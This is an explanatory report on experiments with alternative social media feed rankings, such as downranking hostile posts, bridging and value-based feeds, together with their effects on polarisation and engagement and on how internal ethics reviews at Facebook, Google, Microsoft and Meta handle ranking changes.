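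The choice of outcome also matters. Affective polarisation did not change in either experiment, and it is probably hard to shift in a few weeks because people have usually disliked the other party for years. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are less settled. The Twitter audit measured how people felt about the other side straight after reading a tweet, which is more fleeting still. A tweet could well irritate someone briefly without affecting their answers to a later survey.

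In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, however, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarisation by moving hostile political posts up or down on X. Swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one probably produced null results because it changes too many things at once, and changes the amount of hostility too little, to have the same effect. On Facebook the swap reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset one another.

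The platforms also differ. Political posts made up about half of the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X, which leaves more room for political influence than a feed of mostly personal posts. Experiments that remove a platform altogether make a larger change than those that reorder its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation removed all of Facebook, including its groups, friends and notifications, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from ranking.

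None of these experiments could detect how ranking changes what people write, however long they lasted. In 2018 publishers and political parties told Facebook that its formula was pushing them towards more divisive posts. If they were right, everyone in these experiments was reading posts that publishers and parties had written to rank well, whichever feed they had. One of the researchers on the 2020 project made the related point in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the results do not rule out that social media created polarisation in the past. To measure the effect on what people write, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole towns or countries at once, for long enough that politicians there found it worth changing their posts.

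## What happens when feeds are ranked for other goals

A chronological feed removes a platform's ranking without replacing it with one that serves another goal. Researchers have also built feeds that are ranked for other goals, such as showing people what they say they want or reducing hostility between political parties. Several platforms already include such goals in their ranking. Trials of these feeds give some idea of what ranking can achieve besides engagement, and how much less people might use the app as a result.

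### Building a different objective

The designer first chooses a value and defines it precisely enough to recognise in a post. "Less hostility" is too vague, but most people can tell whether a post insults someone. People or software then rate each post for that quality. The designer can rank by the rating alone, or add it to the engagement score:

new score(u, i) = engagement score(u, i) + k × g(i)

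Here g(i) is the rating of post i, and k is how much the rating counts compared with engagement. In the earlier example, a friend's photograph of a new kitchen scored 0.40 and a quarrel about parking scored 0.90. Suppose a hostility classifier rates the photograph 0 and the quarrel 1. If k is −0.3, the quarrel's score drops to 0.60 and it still ranks first. If k is −0.6, its score drops to 0.30 and the photograph ranks first.

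Classifiers can also measure the wrong thing. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that they dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly picked out long comments.

The last step is to give the new feed to randomly chosen people and compare them with a control group. Researchers without a platform's cooperation usually do this with a browser extension, which intercepts the posts a platform sends and reorders them before the user sees them. Most of these experiments therefore reorder posts that the platform has already picked, largely for engagement.

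### Ranking by users' answers and values

A platform can rank by stated preference by predicting how users would answer a question such as "Do you want to see more posts like this?" instead of predicting their reactions. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they already used surveys about individual posts. A platform that picks respondents at random avoids hearing only from the people who click the most. But predicting everyone else's answers is hard. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Predictions that weak may improve a feed on average, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person wants a particular post.

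Users can instead say which values they want a feed to promote. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. Each rating is multiplied by the weight for that value, and the post's score is the sum of the results. If someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and all other values to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, the model's ratings were on average slightly closer to the human consensus than a single human rater's were.

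The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The system re-ranked posts from each person's feed by one of their most important values at a time and showed the new feed beside X's version, without labels. Participants identified the re-ranked feed 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7 per cent for caring but 47.1 per cent, no better than chance, for avoiding upsetting others, which was tested with only 17 people.

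In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. Moving additional sliders beyond that made little difference. People can therefore see the controls' effect, but someone who adjusts several values will often be unable to tell whether the platform has followed their instructions. A company could offer sliders that did very little, and many users might not notice. Both experiments measured recognition, not whether people preferred the new feeds or would still use them a month later.

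### Moving hostile posts down on X

Piccardi and colleagues, whose experiment did change affective polarisation, chose the goal themselves and defined it narrowly. They had a language model check political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

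In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X, all Democrats or Republicans, completed the ten-day study. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts to other people's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent.

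Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. When asked within the feed, people who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness, and people who saw more hostility reported more of both. These differences in mood had disappeared when participants were surveyed the day after the study.

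Opposite changes produced opposite results, which is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. Participants were also unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since about three-quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. But both main results only just reached statistical significance, and no later survey checked whether the warmth lasted longer than the anger. The researchers also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, and did so a few months before an election.

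### Bridging and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide value. One method ranks each post by its score from the side that likes it less. Suppose one post scores 5 out of 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans, and another scores 4 and 3. Their averages are equal, but the second post ranks higher because its lower score is 3 rather than 2.

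X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts. It favours notes that are found helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Facebook tried the idea on comments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful than those that attracted only one side.

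The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested bridging and related ideas outside the companies. Researchers submitted 21 designs, and judges chose eight finalists, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's newsletter. Three of these went into the experiment, and the organisers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users on desktop computers. The organisers screened about 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. They randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to a control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking, and one-seventh to each of five rankers:

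- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if software from Google's Jigsaw unit rated them highly for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model thought both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable and interesting. The team did not systematically check the model's guesses.
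- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the topics in a person's feed. They made up at most 15 per cent of it.

The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the ranker had no effect.

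| | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
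| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Reported for all five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The polarisation measure combined people's warmth towards each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. It fell by about 0.03 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to roughly the 49th percentile. The gap in warmth between the parties, which averaged 40 degrees, shrank by about 1.5 degrees, but that result on its own narrowly missed statistical significance. Stray and colleagues compare it with the gap's long-run growth in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year, and with the 2.1-degree change in the experiment on X. The second comparison is loose because Piccardi's team measured warmth towards opponents, whereas a gap between parties can also shrink when people cool towards their own side.

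People's reported experiences got slightly worse. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers suggest that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer", and admit that they never had a proper round of user testing.

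The alternative rankings did not detectably change well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for it, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve that knowledge. Trust in people generally, a secondary measure, rose slightly.

The researchers had planned to pool the five rankers, which gave them a better chance of detecting a small effect. But the pooled figure only indicates whether rankers designed by informed researchers tend to reduce polarisation. A platform would need to choose a particular ranker, and the experiment was too small to establish which works best. It also had ten main outcomes, so one of them could quite easily have reached significance by chance. The result is more believable because all five estimates point the same way, although they share a control group, and because the experiment on X found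 something similar.

The pooled figures for time are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, which started about a month before the others. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The pooled figures may therefore mostly describe those two rankers, and the overall changes may have been smaller than published.

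The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The organisers reasonably expect that changing the phone feeds too would reduce polarisation more. The figures on time spent are less useful because they cover only desktop use, and someone who got bored with Facebook on a laptop could have opened it on a phone without the researchers knowing. Three of the rankers started in October and the last survey came in January, so the attitude results reflect roughly three to four months of changed feeds. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, though dropout rates were similar with and without a new ranker.

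### Whether social goods always cost engagement

Three of the five rankers increased time on X by at least 0.19 minutes a day, and two of those increases were clearly distinguishable from zero, so X's own system was probably not getting all the time it could from these users. This weakens the argument that ranking for another goal can only reduce engagement or leave it unchanged, because that argument assumes the existing system already gets as much engagement as it can. The organisers say they do not know why X differed from the other platforms.

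On Facebook, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day, nearly 7 per cent of the roughly five and a half minutes that participants averaged there on a desktop. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the strict definition of bridging, reduced time on X by about a sixth and did not clearly reduce polarisation.

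The evidence from the hostility experiment on whether less hostile feeds reduce engagement is mixed. The version that Piccardi and colleagues released in 2024 found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, whereas The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. These accounts are compatible if engagement fell slightly. In the 2024 version, people liked 4.15 per cent of posts in the less hostile feed and 4.96 per cent in the ordinary one, a difference that could have been chance. Any fall may have been small because, in the same data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

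A ranking change that lowers engagement at first can also gain a company users over several years, so a company that judges the change after two weeks can draw the wrong conclusion. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from the companies, through executives' statements, leaked files and the workshop, and outsiders cannot check most of it. In one Facebook test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The change that mattered most was that Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and sites built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first and then recovered.

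Workshop participants generally believed that many quality scores increase long-run retention, and the paper concludes that surveys about individual posts can do so too. Many participants said that quality and predicted engagement often conflict, particularly for political and health content. Both can be true, because someone may click on a misleading headline today and stop using the app next year. But the companies have an interest in believing that ranking for quality is profitable, and they choose which results to publish. The paper notes that the weights that maximise retention are hard to estimate, since testing many combinations would take many long experiments.

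Most of these quality scores protect users from junk, and users who tire of it can leave. Hostility also harms people without accounts, who don't appear in retention figures. Evidence that removing clickbait benefits the company therefore doesn't show whether reducing hostility between groups would benefit it too.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues could control the whole ranking instead of reordering posts the platform had chosen. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they gave 2,000 users an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that reduced the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content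 than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The third feed contained less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

The university published two conflicting descriptions of how the third feed worked. The press release says the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, says the feed only reduced the prominence of the most dominant accounts and made no decisions about content. If the press release is right, the reduction in toxicity was partly built into the feed's design, but if the Kellogg Insight article is right, limiting a few dominant accounts was enough to produce it, which would be a more interesting finding.

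Brady told the school's magazine that the new feed did not bore people into leaving. But under the instructions in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), participants had to use Bluesky "in certain ways for 8 weeks". The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people enjoyed the feed than about whether they would keep coming back. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building similar Bluesky feeds that anyone can choose, which would be a fairer test of whether people return.

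Ranking for social goods therefore does not always reduce engagement, but there is no good evidence that it usually avoids doing so. The loss seems to depend on the platform, the goal and how long the company is willing to wait. Where a better feed threatens profits, companies may not adopt it voluntarily. Jason Burton and colleagues, who ran a separate experiment on how ranking affects beliefs, suggest that regulation may then be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

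### Feeds that tell people what they want to hear

Ranking by stated preference has a different risk. If a Democrat says she wants fewer angry posts and also rates Republicans' posts lower than Democrats', a system that follows her ratings will show her fewer angry posts and fewer posts by Republicans. In the Twitter audit *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ranking by people's own ratings reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it might also reinforce echo chambers.

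Value controls could have a similar effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that when participants in the second slider experiment could adjust all 19 values, 94 per cent chose weights that at least loosely matched the values they already held. The average match was moderate (a correlation of 0.39), and someone who asks for more posts about caring could still see them from people of any politics. But values differ between parties, so a user who turns tradition down and equality up will probably see fewer conservatives.

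How much this matters is uncertain. Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources in 2020 and did not detectably change their attitudes, so such content may do less harm than people fear. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the two rankers with the clearest effects on polarisation treated opposing views differently. Add News brought in outlets from across the political spectrum, and users reported worse experiences. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered existing posts, so it could rank insults from either side lower without removing anyone, and users did not report detectably worse experiences.

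Users can also choose to see opposing views. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they would normally disagree with. Participants knew what they were subscribing to, and the experiment reduced polarisation by about 0.03 SD, much the same as the five rankers did.

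## How internal ethics reviews are designed

A company will drop a change that makes its feed more hostile only if someone inside notices the harm and can raise it before the launch decision. Internal reviews are supposed to make this possible, but they differ widely in what they examine, and some have no power to block a change.

### The parts of a review

An internal ethics review has a trigger, the condition that sends a project to reviewers. Some companies review every launch, while others review only projects that involve a sensitive topic or a risky use. At the second kind of company, a feed team could double the weight on predicted replies without a review if the change involved neither.

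If a change needs review, the team submits a description of it, which may be a short questionnaire or a long impact assessment of whom the product could affect and how it could hurt them. Reviewers depend heavily on this document. One engineer might write that the change helps conversations reach more people, and another that it shows people more arguments. Both descriptions could be accurate, but reviewers will ask more questions about the second.

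The reviewers then need a standard. With a written rule, they can decide fairly definitely whether, for example, a product deletes personal data when a user asks. They are much more likely to disagree about whether a product meets a principle such as Meta's aim to "bring people closer together", since even neighbours who quarrel under a post are in a sense interacting.

Reviewers may approve the change, refuse it, ask for more tests, or approve it on conditions, such as applying the new weight only to friends' posts. Someone more senior may be able to overrule them. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), based on interviews with technology workers, reports that managers sometimes turned down requests to delay a launch. If the company records its reasons, the next team with a similar idea has a precedent to address. If it also rechecks the feed some months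 later, it may find harms that the reviewers missed. Ranking changes need this later check more than most other changes do, because nobody can be sure in advance how publishers will respond to a new weight.

### Research review at Facebook

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to study whether emotions spread from one user to another. One researcher from Facebook and two from Cornell University later published the results in a scientific journal. Weeks after publication, in July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

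In the emotional contagion study, software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. For some users, each positive post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. For others, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. According to the paper, which accompanies Verma's notice, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the size researchers usually call small. The study counted words, so it could not measure how anyone felt. The small average effects could also hide larger effects on a few vulnerable people.

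Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules that protect people in research. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, recalled the researchers telling her that Cornell had approved the work as the analysis of a "pre-existing dataset". No outside body had therefore reviewed the experiment, which involved more than half a million people, before it began. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies this as one of the two main complaints, along with the lack of any consent beyond Facebook's terms of service.

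Facebook changed its review procedure that October. In *Research at Facebook*, its chief technology officer, Schroepfer, conceded that the company should have considered non-experimental methods and had a wider, more senior group review the plan. Studies of particular groups of people, or of deeply personal matters such as emotions, would now go through an enhanced review.

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how Facebook's review process worked two years later. An employee proposed a study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing a button's colour, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five. The group weighed the benefits to Facebook, its users and society against the risks, often with advice from other experts. A study sent to the group could begin only if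 all five members agreed.

All five members were Facebook employees. Rey Junco, an education researcher, objected that "you need someone on that review board who can't get fired", as MIT Technology Review reported. Another weakness was that the group would normally see only what a research lead chose to send it. Under these rules the contagion study would have gone to the group, since it concerned emotions. But its authors also described it as one of the tests Facebook continually runs on its ranking algorithm, in this case to see whether emotional posts are more engaging. A team that ran the same test to raise comment numbers, with no plans to publish, could have presented it as a routine product improvement.

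By 2025 Meta had a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and eating disorders, according to a letter from senators citing whistleblowers' documents (U.S. Senate, 2025). It is unclear whether this replaced the group of five. Former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn testified that staff in sensitive areas had to get lawyers' approval at every stage (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Meta disputes that its lawyers could approve or reject projects, as senators noted in their written questions to Sattizahn (2025). If a review process can stop harmful experiments, it can also stop studies that would have uncovered harm.

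### Review against published principles at Google

Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and began checking projects against them. This kind of review can consider questions that privacy rules don't cover. Data & Society gives the example of whether Google should accept a military contract that helps automate warfare. To answer, the company has to compare the consequences with whatever it values besides money.

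However, the company also writes the principles and can change them. In February 2025, Google dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. A proposal that conflicted with the list in January might have passed in March, even with the same reviewers and procedure.

In early 2024, Google also split up Responsible Innovation, the central team that had checked projects against the principles, and moved most of the team's staff into the division that deals with abuse of Google's services. Google's 2026 progress report mentions both the expert reviews of AI launches and Google DeepMind's release forum.

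### Sensitive uses at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists three triggers for closer review of the company's projects. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets healthcare first would qualify, as would cameras that could deter people from gathering in a public square.

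At Microsoft, teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the review programme. They also complete an impact assessment, with company guidance on uses they did not design the system for, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A single feature can be enough to trigger a review. One Microsoft case study describes a team that put an AI system's memory feature through a sensitive-use review.

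Microsoft's sensitive-use review programme handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of all those it has received since 2019. Over 30 per cent involved AI agents or other tools that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30 per cent were systems for particular customers. A separate, broader review covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. In that review, employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns requirements that match the level of risk. In 2025 Microsoft also started a programme to advise on new capabilities that its policies do not yet cover, which it now runs together with the sensitive-use reviews.

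A review can end in refusal. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A count of cases does not show how many ended in refusal. The council that oversees the whole effort includes vice-presidents from engineering and sales, so some of the people responsible for the reviews are also responsible for the products.

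### Risk review across all launches at Meta

A wider range of work triggers a review at Meta than at Google or Microsoft. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. It compares each one with hundreds of standing requirements, such as a deadline for deleting data when a user asks. Senior experts decide cases that the requirements do not cover, and Meta turns their decisions into new requirements. It also continuously checks whether products still comply.

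Meta's review procedure began as a privacy review, which current and former employees say the company has had to carry out since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. In March 2026 Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, announced in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the procedure was becoming a company-wide Risk Review that also covers safety and security. Protti wrote that AI would usually make a first pass, with manual work as the fallback.

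By then, Meta had been automating its reviews for about a year. Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies for itself that it has done this. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but the team decides whether to request this. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of risks to young people and of integrity, which covers violent content and falsehoods.

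Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and audited the results for projects that people did not assess. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, called the coverage a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and gives an instant decision, but said the software applies rules people wrote in advance and passes anything it flags to a person.

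The two accounts differ more over what to call the procedure than over how it works. People who write a rule that software applies to a thousand products have made a decision, but only about the kinds of product they had in mind. Meta also concedes in its reply that people don't assess every project individually. If the 90 per cent figure held for all 1,800 projects a month, people would review about 180 of them.

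Automation may well improve some reviews, since software can check data deletion deadlines consistently across many forms. Katie Harbath, a former policy official at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work but that people still needed to check it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried about leaving judgements to product teams, whom Meta evaluates partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". The advocacy group EPIC argues that assessing risk requires an understanding of who will use a product, in what setting, and whom it will affect. That objection is much stronger for ranking, where the harm depends on what people post and who reads it, than for deletion deadlines.

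An earlier version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that over 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy by the end of 2023, up from a few hundred four years earlier. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation because technology could now do routine work. According to sources inside the company cited by CPO Magazine, at least 100 people lost their jobs or moved to other ones.

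### Specialists in product teams and advisers outside

Meta also places privacy specialists inside its product groups, and twice a year product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks planning privacy work. Microsoft has "champions" in its product groups who help colleagues apply its rules. A specialist on the team can hear about an idea early, when it is still easy to change. But she may have to tell close colleagues that they should abandon months of work, and she may report to the same manager as they do.

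A reviewer's brief also affects which harms she finds. A privacy specialist will look for misuse of personal data and could find nothing wrong with a feed that sets neighbours against one another. Krieger's Responsible Innovation team at Meta had a broader remit, to consider the possible downsides of products, but the company closed it in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022).

Outside advisers do not depend on the company for their careers. Google appointed a board of them in March 2019 to advise on AI. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove her over the foundation's stance on LGBTQ rights. Google closed the board after about a week, according to Kaye's *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*. The board would have met four times that year and had little authority,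 so it might not have changed much even if Google had kept it.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018, named its members publicly and promised to publish any reports they wrote. The company followed the board's first recommendation by giving its AI developers a day of training on bias. Most of the members resigned in 2022. Public reports give such a board some influence even without a veto, because outsiders can see when the company ignores its advice. Meta still consults groups of outside experts on subjects including AI, wearable devices and advertising. It says these groups inform its decisions, which is a weaker role than having the right to approve them.

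| | Trigger | Timing | Who reviews | Power to stop a launch | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook research review | Any proposed study, with a fuller review for sensitive ones | Before the study starts | Employees | Could block a study, but did not rule on products | Meta had a separate protocol for sensitive research by 2025 |
| Google's AI Principles reviews | AI launches and new models | Before release | Company experts | A forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases | Active; Google split up the central team in 2024 |
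| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses | Possible harm to life opportunities, health or rights | Before release, sometimes early in development | Employees in a central office | Microsoft says it has declined some applications | Active, alongside a newer programme on emerging technologies |
| Meta's Risk Review | New or changed products, features and data practices | During development and before launch | Software first, with employees for harder cases | Teams must meet the requirements before launch | Active; the new name for Privacy Review since 2026 |
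| Specialists in product teams | None, since they are there throughout | From the planning stage | Employees in the product group | Mainly advice | Active at Meta and Microsoft; Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 |
| Outside advisory boards | Whatever the company or board chooses to discuss | At occasional meetings | Outsiders whom the company picks | Advice only | Google closed its board in 2019; Meta still consults outside groups |

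### Ethical processes and ethical outcomes

The table compares processes. Data & Society's essay distinguishes an ethical process, such as a review team going through an engineering document, from an ethical outcome, such as a cloud company turning down a contract with an abusive government.

A company can have a sound review process without getting a good outcome, or get a good outcome by chance. Suppose a team wants to double the weight its ranking system gives to replies. The team describes the change honestly, and five reviewers consult a psychologist before approving it with a page of reasons. Six months later, people in one town are shouting at each other in council meetings over posts that the new ranking spread. At another company, an engineer drops the same idea because he dislikes online arguments. The second company got the better outcome without a review, but it can hardly rely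 on its next engineer to feel the same way.

In the emotional contagion study, the process was poor and the measured effect was tiny. The small effect does not answer the critics, because the researchers ran the experiment to measure the effect and could not have known its size beforehand. People can also have a claim to be asked before someone experiments on them, whether or not the experiment hurts them.

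Companies mostly publish figures about the review process. Microsoft's 450 cases and Meta's 1,800 reviews a month show that the procedures are used often. To judge outcomes, an outsider would need to know how many products the reviews changed, what the changes were, and what happened to people afterwards.

### Why ranking changes escape review

Most triggers for review are something new or sensitive, such as a new product, a new use of data or a study of teenagers. Raising a ranking weight from 5 to 6 is none of these, because it uses data the company already has, in an existing product, and applies to everyone.

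Under Facebook's 2016 research rules, a lead could have approved such a change as a standard product improvement. Microsoft's criteria would cover it only if someone showed how the weight on replies could lead to an injury or a lost right, and hostility between neighbours does not clearly count as either. A system like Meta's could catch it if it had a requirement about hostility, but someone would first have to define hostility and set a limit on it.

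Exempting small changes from review saves reviewers' time. If a feed team runs ten tests a week and five reviewers each spend two hours on every test, each reviewer spends half the working week on that one team. The exemption is sensible when the changes have separate effects, as changes to button colours usually do.

A review that assesses each ranking change separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose a company reviews any change that increases hostile posts by more than 2 per cent, and its engineers make twenty changes in a year that each increase them by 1 per cent. None of the changes would be reviewed, but together they would increase hostile posts by about 22 per cent (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). Engineers can make changes at about that pace. Between August and early December 2026, X used five successive weights for its "not interested" button alone.

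Feeds also change when nobody alters a ranking weight, because the model keeps learning from users' reactions. If thousands of people reply angrily to posts about their towns' schools, the feed may start to show more angry posts, but no team will fill in a review questionnaire because none has launched anything.

Large changes are easier to catch because a rebuild as large as "meaningful social interactions" is an obvious candidate for review under almost any rule. Allyn and Bond report that Meta's human reviewers used to ask whether new features could worsen the spread of misleading or toxic content. They also list critical algorithm updates among the changes that the automated system would now mostly approve.

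A company could catch the smaller changes by reviewing the feed at fixed intervals as well as at each launch. Twice a year, reviewers could compare the feeds of users kept on an older version with everyone else's and judge whether the total change, including any rise in hostility, was acceptable. They would need a different method for harm that spreads between the two groups or falls on people without accounts.

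## How review findings enter the decision to launch

A review may find that a ranking change would make a feed more hostile, but someone still has to decide whether to launch the change. The case counts that companies publish do not show how often a review affects that decision.

### What counts as a changed decision

A review changes a decision if the company acts differently than it would have without the review. If a reviewer objects to a team's plan to double the weight on predicted replies, the team may drop the plan, delay it, or alter it, perhaps by doubling the weight only for friends' posts. If the team instead files the objection and launches as planned, the review has not changed the decision, though the file could help somebody later.

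Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without a review can change how much influence the review appears to have had. If the doubled weight also drove users away in tests, the team would probably have dropped it anyway. If the team launches exactly what it submitted, the review may still have had an effect, because engineers who expected questions about hostility may have proposed a milder change.

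*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) makes this comparison for academic papers that reviewers at AI conferences had flagged for ethical concerns. The researchers read the complete review histories of 25 cases. In 11, the research appeared to have changed by resubmission. In six, the practice in question was already in place, and in eight there was no apparent change. Anyone who saw only the final versions might have credited the reviewers with 17 improvements instead of 11. The researchers picked cases to cover all three outcomes, so the numbers do not indicate how common each one is.

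Outsiders can seldom sort a company's launches in this way, because they see what the company released but not what it had planned. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) points out that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch. Employees who could describe those products have often signed non-disclosure agreements, one of the reasons people gave for refusing interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). Even the AI ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) often admitted that they had little insight into what product teams finally decided and why, though they could say a great deal about how they found and measured problems.

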